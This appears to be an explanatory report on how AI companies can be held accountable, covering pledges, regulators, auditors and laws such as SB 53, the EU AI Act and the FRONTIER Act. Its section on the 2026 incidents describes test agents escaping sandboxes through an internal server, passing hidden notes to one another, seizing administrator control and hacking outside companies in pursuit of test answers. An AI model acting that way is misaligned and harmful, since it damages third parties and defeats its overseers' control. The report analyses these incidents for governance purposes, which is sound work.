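# Holding AI companies accountable: voluntary standards, regulators, fines, auditors and officer duties compared

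## What an AI company has to answer for, and how to test a tool

AI accountability is the branch of AI governance concerned with making the companies that build AI systems answer for their decisions. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers, researchers and the companies themselves have proposed five main tools: voluntary standards, new regulators, fines on the company, independent auditors, and legal duties on named officers. Older industries such as banking and aviation have long used similar tools, so there is some evidence about how they work and how they fail.

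### The four parts of accountability

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. It has four parts. The first is a standard, set before the decision, for what the company ought to do. The second is information that lets an outsider find out what the company did and what it knew at the time. The third is a judge, a person or body other than the decision-maker, with the right to demand an explanation and the competence to understand it. The fourth is a consequence the judge can impose, such as an order to correct the fault, a payment or a ban.

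The political scientist Mark Bovens has a similar account, with three conditions: information, debate before a competent body, and judgment with consequences. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied those conditions to six existing arrangements for governing AI and rated US regulation of AI medical devices "strong". Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell, a database collects reports of harm, advisory committees hold public proceedings, and the regulator can order a recall or withdraw permission to sell. Rost gave a lower rating to software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, largely because trade-secret claims keep its workings from the people who would have to judge it. These are one analyst's ratings, but they show how a single missing part weakens the rest. The standard should be a separate item on the list because frontier developers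 often write their own in a safety framework, which sets out their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a named person on record for every consequential decision, but concedes that such a record provides only answerability. It becomes accountability when the person's explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy or a sanction.

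### The decisions that matter

The public sees a developer's decision to release a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Five kinds of decision matter most.

An AI company has to answer for five decisions. The first is the decision to train a model, which includes choosing what behaviour to reward. The second is how to test the model, including which dangers to look for, which safeguards to switch off, and what network to run it on. The third is whether to use the model internally, for example in the company's own research. If the company never sells the model, customers and outside reviewers may not know it exists. The fourth is whether to release it. The fifth is whether to keep it running after a warning, which is the easiest decision to overlook because a company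 can make it by doing nothing.

### The five tools

A voluntary standard is a set of rules that companies adopt without being legally required to. A company can adopt one alone, in a safety framework, or with others, as six companies did when they signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Companies have reason to comply because breaking the rules can damage their reputation, and because a contract or law may later refer to the standard.

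A regulator is a public body with powers that a company cannot refuse, such as demanding documents, carrying out inspections or forbidding a release. It needs a statute that grants these powers and staff who can understand the developers' work.

A fine puts a price on breaking a rule. For a company considering a breach, that price is the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability that anyone imposes it.

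An independent auditor examines the company from outside and reports the findings. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own stated rules, and an adequacy assessment judges whether those rules and the company's safeguards are good enough.

A legal duty on a named officer makes one senior individual personally responsible for a defined area. The officer meets this duty by taking reasonable steps, meaning those a competent person in that post would have taken.

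### The incidents of 2026

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 set off the present debate. The company was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. It also reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that OpenAI meant to keep off the open internet.

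OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents got out of their sandboxes, which could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on that server, then found a way to make it pass their requests to the internet. In July, agents looking for the answers to their test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established.

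Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on that brief, write that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only with an audit in July. The dates in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August show that people made several decisions in between. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had taken the server offline, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the holes it knew of, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next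 day and reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's investigators found the company's connection to the intrusion only after a new alert on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

Anthropic then reviewed records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests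 that day, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

The search had missed some transcripts. In a later assessment Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and said that a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe. It also partly withdrew its July view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour fits what their developers intend). It now judged that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on, and it said that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but its overly mild first judgement of its own conduct was the only one available for some weeks.

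### Who decided, and who answered

OpenAI's reports are unusually frank about what its agents did but give much less detail about who decided what. They attribute the advice of 27 June to "on-call response staff" and don't identify who decided to resume testing on 7 July. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board, although the company's responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI's planned remedies include clearer "decision rights" over who may pause an activity and who approves its return, which suggests that nobody had settled this properly before July.

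OpenAI made some of the important decisions even earlier. It had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, and in some training runs it had unintentionally rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by improper means. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Because the company never intended to release the model, a rule that applied only at release would not have covered any of these decisions.

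People disagree about whether to call this a failure of machines or of management. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object that the UN panel presents a lapse of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines corporate liability. That is a little unfair to the panel. Its accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identifies neglect of basic cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson, though its gravest concern is training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The brief offers options but no recommendations, so it leaves open who should answer. The critics have the stronger argument on that point, because we can ask why the tests resumed on 7 July without first explaining why the agents behaved as they did.

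OpenAI explained itself at length, but mostly to reviewers it had chosen. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the review, and the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research (OpenAI, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's part was brief and covered a specific set of questions, rather than a full search for root causes. Public authorities had less information to work with. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's legal threshold for reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other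 states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls significant expense, but it chose that expense itself and could have chosen a smaller one. Anthropic wrote of a "blameless postmortem", a type of review common in engineering that looks for faults in the system and avoids blaming individuals. Such a review is a good way to get people to talk and probably a good way to learn, but a judge and consequences have to come from somewhere else.

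### A release 90 days early

The Hugging Face incident is a confusing test case because the people with authority did not know what their colleagues had seen. This section therefore uses an invented case in which management knows about the problem. A frontier developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue has a new model. Its safety team warns management in writing that the model will not be ready for another 90 days. Management has read the warning and wants to release the model now. Nobody outside the company has seen the warning.

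Such a company takes in about 4.9 billion dollars in 90 days. If the new model would account for only a tenth of that, waiting 90 days means forgoing about 490 million dollars in sales.

Management still has something to answer for even if the early release does no harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a review should judge the decision rather than the outcome: whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. A company can pass this test despite a bad result if it decided carefully, but it cannot excuse ignoring its safety team by pointing out that no harm followed.

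### Five questions for any tool

Each of the five tools would treat this release differently. The same questions bring out the differences:

1. Does the tool act before or after harm?
2. Who learns of the problem?
3. Who can stop the decision?
4. Who bears the cost?
5. Can the company evade it?

Timing matters most when a decision is irreversible. Alabama's subpoena reached OpenAI about six weeks after the breach, too late to protect Hugging Face, though it could still help establish the facts. A later penalty can still deter a company that expects it, so the question about timing has to cover what management believes when it decides as well as when the authorities act.

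Knowledge of a problem tends to stay inside the company where it arose. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies responsible and the companies breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. In the invented case, the outcome depends on one internal document. A tool that neither lets outsiders see that document nor gives employees a safe way to pass it on will take effect only after something has gone wrong.

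According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish at most laboratories, but they cannot halt anything. Inside the company, whether an activity stops often depends on the default. On 27 June, OpenAI's test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the company's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

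To test a tool, we need to know both who a company's bad decision harms and who bears the penalty. The harm can fall on outsiders, as when Hugging Face had to clean up after a test it had no part in. A fine on the company ultimately falls on its shareholders, who may never have heard of the warning, whereas a personal duty falls on an officer who had read it. If the managers who approve the early release stand to gain from it and lose nothing when it fails, the tool has not held them accountable.

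A company can usually evade a rule without breaking it. It can stay below a reporting threshold, or keep a model for internal use when the rule covers only release. It can also let outsiders in but limit what they see. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted in October that the companies being examined still had considerable control over which risks outsiders investigated and what reached the public. The developer in the invented case could more simply call the release a limited preview, or ask the safety team to rewrite its warning as a list of suggestions.

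## Writing a voluntary standard and judging whether it binds

A voluntary standard is the easiest of the five tools to adopt, and the easiest to write so that it requires nothing. How much it requires depends largely on who drafts it, whether outsiders can measure compliance, who may change the text, and what happens after a breach.

### Drafting the text

Companies usually draft these standards themselves, alone or through a trade body. The six signatories of the one-page White House Accord have agreed to coordinate their work on it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, as TNOnline's *EUA* reports. Companies know more about their models than anyone else does, but they also have a stake in what the standard says, because the Accord suggests that its steps may one day become law. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter, argues that the signatories are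 writing rules they already meet and smaller rivals would have to pay to meet. That suspicion is reasonable, although a rule that burdens a small competitor may still be a good one.

A standard is measurable if an outsider could show that a company had broken it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, offers a test. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" put controls in place, and the official says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove them false. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly. The official is slightly too harsh, since the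 text ends by saying that the companies "are committed to doing this", but that line gives no date and specifies no evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

The power to amend a standard matters as much as its wording. If a company can rewrite its standard as soon as it becomes inconvenient, the standard states only the company's current intentions. A drafter can guard against this with a notice period, a duty to publish reasons for changes, and a rule that each model stays subject to the version in force when its testing began. The Accord has no procedure for amendment or withdrawal.

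It has no penalty for a breach either. President Trump called it "morally binding", so any consequences would have to come from customers, journalists and the other signatories.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Accord. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the same White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The text had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the signatories agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

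| Clause | First deadline | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What counts as "robust", and who judges the standards |
| Internal checking team | In place by 31 December 2026 | Whom the team reports to, and whether it can delay a release |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, when the work must end, and who sees the findings |
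| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

The first clause calls for controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, objected that the Accord neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them (Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*). The clause is more specific about one purpose of the controls, which is to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, that wording would have made the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere breaches of the Accord, had it existed then.

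Under the second clause, each company empowers an internal team to check that the controls work and that any faults are fixed. The 2023 White House commitments also included "empowering" safety teams. Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 16 companies that made those commitments, Google and Inflection, had published documents showing they had done this.

The third clause calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so the clause describes a compliance audit, and an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text sets no auditor qualifications, independence test or method, and doesn't require the results to be published. Sanger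 (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle, but none of the four clauses mentions these experts.

Under the fourth clause, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and is to ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. On paper this is the most useful clause, because bad news can reach the board without going through the managers who want to release a model. But the committee could read a damning report, ask for another one and let the release go ahead, and the Accord adds no liability for directors who do that.

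AI Central says that every signatory already ran all four layers when it signed. The December deadlines cast some doubt on this, since they allow companies a month to form teams that AI Central says already existed. The Accord may therefore change practice for at least some signatories. Whether the public can see that change will depend on what the companies choose to release.

### The record of earlier pledges

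The Accord's closest predecessor is the eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and looked for proof in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

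The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta scored 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives two averages for it, 17 and 22.9 per cent, and its scores for individual companies fit the lower one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so people can trace their origin, but many companies earned full marks because they made no models that generate either.

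A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no published proof. Companies have good reason, for example, not to publish how they guard their model weights. Some of the scoring was also generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides abuse from detection. The scores can't show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour either, since the companies that scored well may have been doing these things anyway. The most telling result is how little anyone could establish, since the White House had asked for public promises without creating any way to check them. The Accord has the same gap.

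A company's own safety framework can be far more specific than a joint pledge, but two such frameworks came under strain in 2026. One was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company had promised since 2023 to pause training more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody. The new version offers regular risk reports and a safety roadmap, and separately lists what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

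Kaplan's argument is serious, because a pause by the most cautious developer may only change who leads. But Anthropic could have raised the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise and took credit for it. A promise to make a sacrifice is worth little if the company can withdraw it once the sacrifice looks likely.

In September, by contrast, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Reuters reported that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. So a voluntary standard can stop a release, even at a company under heavy commercial pressure. The circumstances were unusual, though. OpenAI was still answering for the Hugging Face incident, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating it, and the White House meeting was days away. The delay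 was also fairly short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. No outsider could have ordered OpenAI to hold the model back or held Anthropic to its promise.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries tried self-regulation after disasters, with different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes on pollution, safety and community relations that every member had to join. For at least its first decade, the programme relied on self-reporting and did not require outside certification, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

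Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report under federal law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with relatively dirty plants were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

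King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation without doing the work. Their study was observational, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants, but that they had fewer accidents. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, a pledge works better on harms that also hurt the company making it.

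US utilities with nuclear reactors set up a tougher system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to spend about two weeks inside a plant, watching people work. INPO grades the plant and discusses the result with the utility's chief executive, and the chief executives learn one another's grades. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account, so a poor grade costs the utility money.

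INPO is backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a reactor. That backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the utility to change. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the utility's board bluntly that top management was at fault, and the chairman and the president soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that utilities were willing to police one another because a second serious accident at any plant might have ended nuclear power throughout the country.

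It is hard to tell how much of the later improvement in reactor safety INPO caused. Every US nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the commission was tightening its own rules over the same years. Still, INPO had inspectors, grades, a financial consequence and a regulator to fall back on, while early Responsible Care had none of these. INPO also kept its reports private, which may have made plant staff more candid. That secrecy is tolerable only because a public body that can close a plant also inspects it.

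Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry in having few companies, whose reputations depend on one another. In other respects it is closer to the chemical industry, or worse. Utilities in the 1980s seldom competed for the same customers and could easily share their lessons, while AI developers are racing one another and treat much of what an inspector would want to see as trade secrets.

### Technical standards and the EU code

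Companies can also adopt a voluntary standard that someone else wrote and that they cannot change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and suggests tasks under each. The framework has no pass mark and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so a company's claim to follow it can mean quite different things.

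ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, does have requirements that an outside body can certify. A company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct faults. The certificate covers this management system, not the safety of any particular model, so a company could keep its certificate while releasing a model that its own safety team thought unready, provided it had followed and recorded its process.

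The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has more force because it is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way, and the code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they do. Its safety chapter commits them to release a model only if they have judged its most serious risks acceptable, and to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why. Each company still defines what counts as acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI committed to signing the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to *The Week in AI Governance*, by the blogger thezvi. Meta must therefore show in some other way that it complies with the Act.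 The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since August 2026.

### How a promise acquires legal force

The oldest way to enforce a company's voluntary commitments in the United States is the law against deception. The FTC can act against a company whose claims mislead consumers about something that matters to them. It brought its first internet privacy case in 1998 against GeoCities, a web-hosting company that had misdescribed what it did with its members' personal details. It later treated many companies' privacy policies as enforceable promises.

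The same reasoning could apply to safety promises. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a current FTC inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. AI Central reports that the inquiry concerns what the companies disclosed and how they contained their agents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines with the signatories. If a company announces that an independent auditor has tested its controls, the FTC can check whether that is true. It could do little about a company that says only that it believes controls should be robust. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to promise little and to keep their promises vague.

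A contract avoids that problem if the buyer insists on precise terms. A government agency, a large customer or an insurer can copy a safety commitment into a contract and reserve the right to inspect, withhold payment or terminate. CFIUS gets strict terms from companies because it can stand in the way of the deal they want. But usually only the parties can enforce a contract. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and would usually have had no claim under OpenAI's customer contracts.

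Three states have gone further, with laws that build on a developer's own safety framework, though as of early December 2026 only California's framework duty is in force. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, and the state can penalise them for failing to follow it (La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027. Under Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, a ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework starts on 1 January 2027, and the duty to have a framework starts a year later (National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

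These laws let companies write their own rules but specify what the rules must cover. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the Illinois law requires a framework to explain how the developer uses national and international standards, which gives documents such as NIST's an indirect legal role. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. This second requirement covers models that never go on sale, like the one behind the Hugging Face incident. From 2028, outside auditors will check each year whether the large developers comply.

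The approach has two weak points. First, SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the OpenAI break-in fell outside its scope. Second, each company sets its own standard. A strict framework exposes a company to more penalties than a lax one, and California lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Publication does let outsiders compare companies' rules and notice when they get weaker, but state officials seem to doubt that this is enough. On 18 November, California put forward recommendations that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI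 Safety Leader With Framework*).

### The case for voluntary rules

The best argument for a voluntary standard is speed. The companies signed the Accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, while Illinois gives developers almost 18 months from the governor's signature to publish a framework. Models can be out of date within months, so a modest rule adopted now may prevent more harm than a good one adopted in two years.

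Voluntary standards also draw on developers' expertise. Few people outside these companies know how an agent gets out of a sandbox or which warning signs come first, and detailed technical requirements written into law could be obsolete before they took effect. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay useful longer than instructions on how to build a model. Voluntary rules also let companies try different methods and drop the ones that fail, which is harder once a method is in a statute. California could require safety frameworks in 2025 partly because several companies had spent two years writing them.

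All of this supports voluntary rules as a first draft, but not leaving them voluntary once people know what works. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration recognised at the time that pledges alone would not be enough, and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overturned. The signatories of the 2026 Accord partly concede this, writing that it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

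### The early release under a pledge

If the developer in the invented case has signed the Accord and takes it seriously, the safety team's warning goes to the independent board committee before the release. Directors who might otherwise never have heard of the warning then have to decide what to do. This is useful, but the committee may still approve the release, and no clause requires anyone to tell the public or the government about the warning.

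The company's own framework could do more to constrain management, depending on its wording. Suppose it says: "Management will take the advice of the safety team into account before release." Management can comply by reading the advice, then release the model anyway. A stronger version would say: "The company will not release a model until the head of safety has confirmed in writing that it meets the thresholds in this framework. Only the independent board committee may override this rule, and it must publish its reasons before the release." Under this wording, management cannot release the model on its own authority without breaking the framework. If the thresholds concern catastrophic risk, California could treat the breach as a violation of SB 53, and a public statement that the company had followed its framework would be false.

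A company that had signed the EU code and wanted to sell the model in Europe would also have to explain to the AI Office why it considered the risks acceptable. It would then have to either mention its safety team's objection or leave it out and risk someone finding the document.

The managers personally lose little under any of these arrangements, and they could avoid the pledge more easily by amending the framework the day before the release. California law would allow them 30 days to publish the change and their reasons, and by then customers would have been using the model for a month. A drafter who wants the pledge to hold should therefore keep each model under the rules that applied when its safety tests began.

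## Giving a regulator power to inspect and to stop

A company can change its own pledge but not a regulator's powers, which only lawmakers can change. Lawmakers can give a regulator up to four powers: to demand information, set binding rules, license models in advance and order a halt. These powers differ greatly in cost, and a regulator can have one without the others, so drafters should decide on each separately.

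### Four powers and their costs

The power to demand information interferes least with a company's work, and the other three are of little use without it. In the invented case, an official with this power could read the safety team's warning before the release, but would first have to know what to ask for. Requiring the developer to routinely file every written safety objection would solve that problem, though it might make staff more careful about what they write down. The regulator would also have to guard its files, because criminals and foreign governments would value a record of a model's weaknesses.

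Ministers set up Britain's AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research body with no statutory powers, so it tests only the models that developers agree to give it. These tests can produce good evidence, but a developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline the test.

Under binding rules, companies no longer set their own standards. Such rules also address Jared Kaplan's objection to Anthropic pausing alone, because they can stop its competitors too. But a mistake in a binding rule affects the whole industry until officials correct it.

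If a licence is required, the company may not proceed until the regulator agrees, so any doubt or delay holds up the release. The US requires this kind of approval for new drugs and nuclear reactors. The case for a licence is strongest where nobody can undo the harm. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, no later order can retrieve the copies. But a slow regulator would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones, and large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. A licence required only for release would also not have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

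When a regulator has the power to halt a model, companies can carry on until it intervenes. Officials don't have to examine every model, but they must find the dangerous one in time. If the new model in the invented case would bring in a tenth of the developer's revenue, mistakenly suspending it for 45 days would cost the developer about $247 million in sales. That is a good reason to require hearings and deadlines, provided they don't make the power too slow to use.

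### The EU's first inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office has had three of these powers over general-purpose models, in some form, since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. The AI Act also allows the Office to restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The Office does not license models, but companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

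The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice". That is sensible while its new AI Office still has a lot to learn, but companies may conclude that they will never have to do more than talk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months will affect whether companies take the EU code of practice seriously.

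The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

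The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from 4 December, cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

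The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the summer's break-ins happened during tests. Lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

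The text gives the Commission some support. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from developing them as well as from selling them. But "real-world testing" normally means testing that a company plans, and OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their agents contained. Article 55 may also not cover a model that never reaches the market. The duties already applied when the break-ins happened, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August.

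The official's reading seems right as policy, since the alternative would leave some of the most dangerous work outside the law. But under that reading the Commission could, oddly, penalise a company after its agents had escaped but not inspect the sandbox beforehand. Legislators can avoid this dispute in a new law by stating that it covers internal testing.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

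The most detailed American design is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days and receive reports of serious incidents. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

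The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too immediate. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it.

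A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it, but only after a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims.

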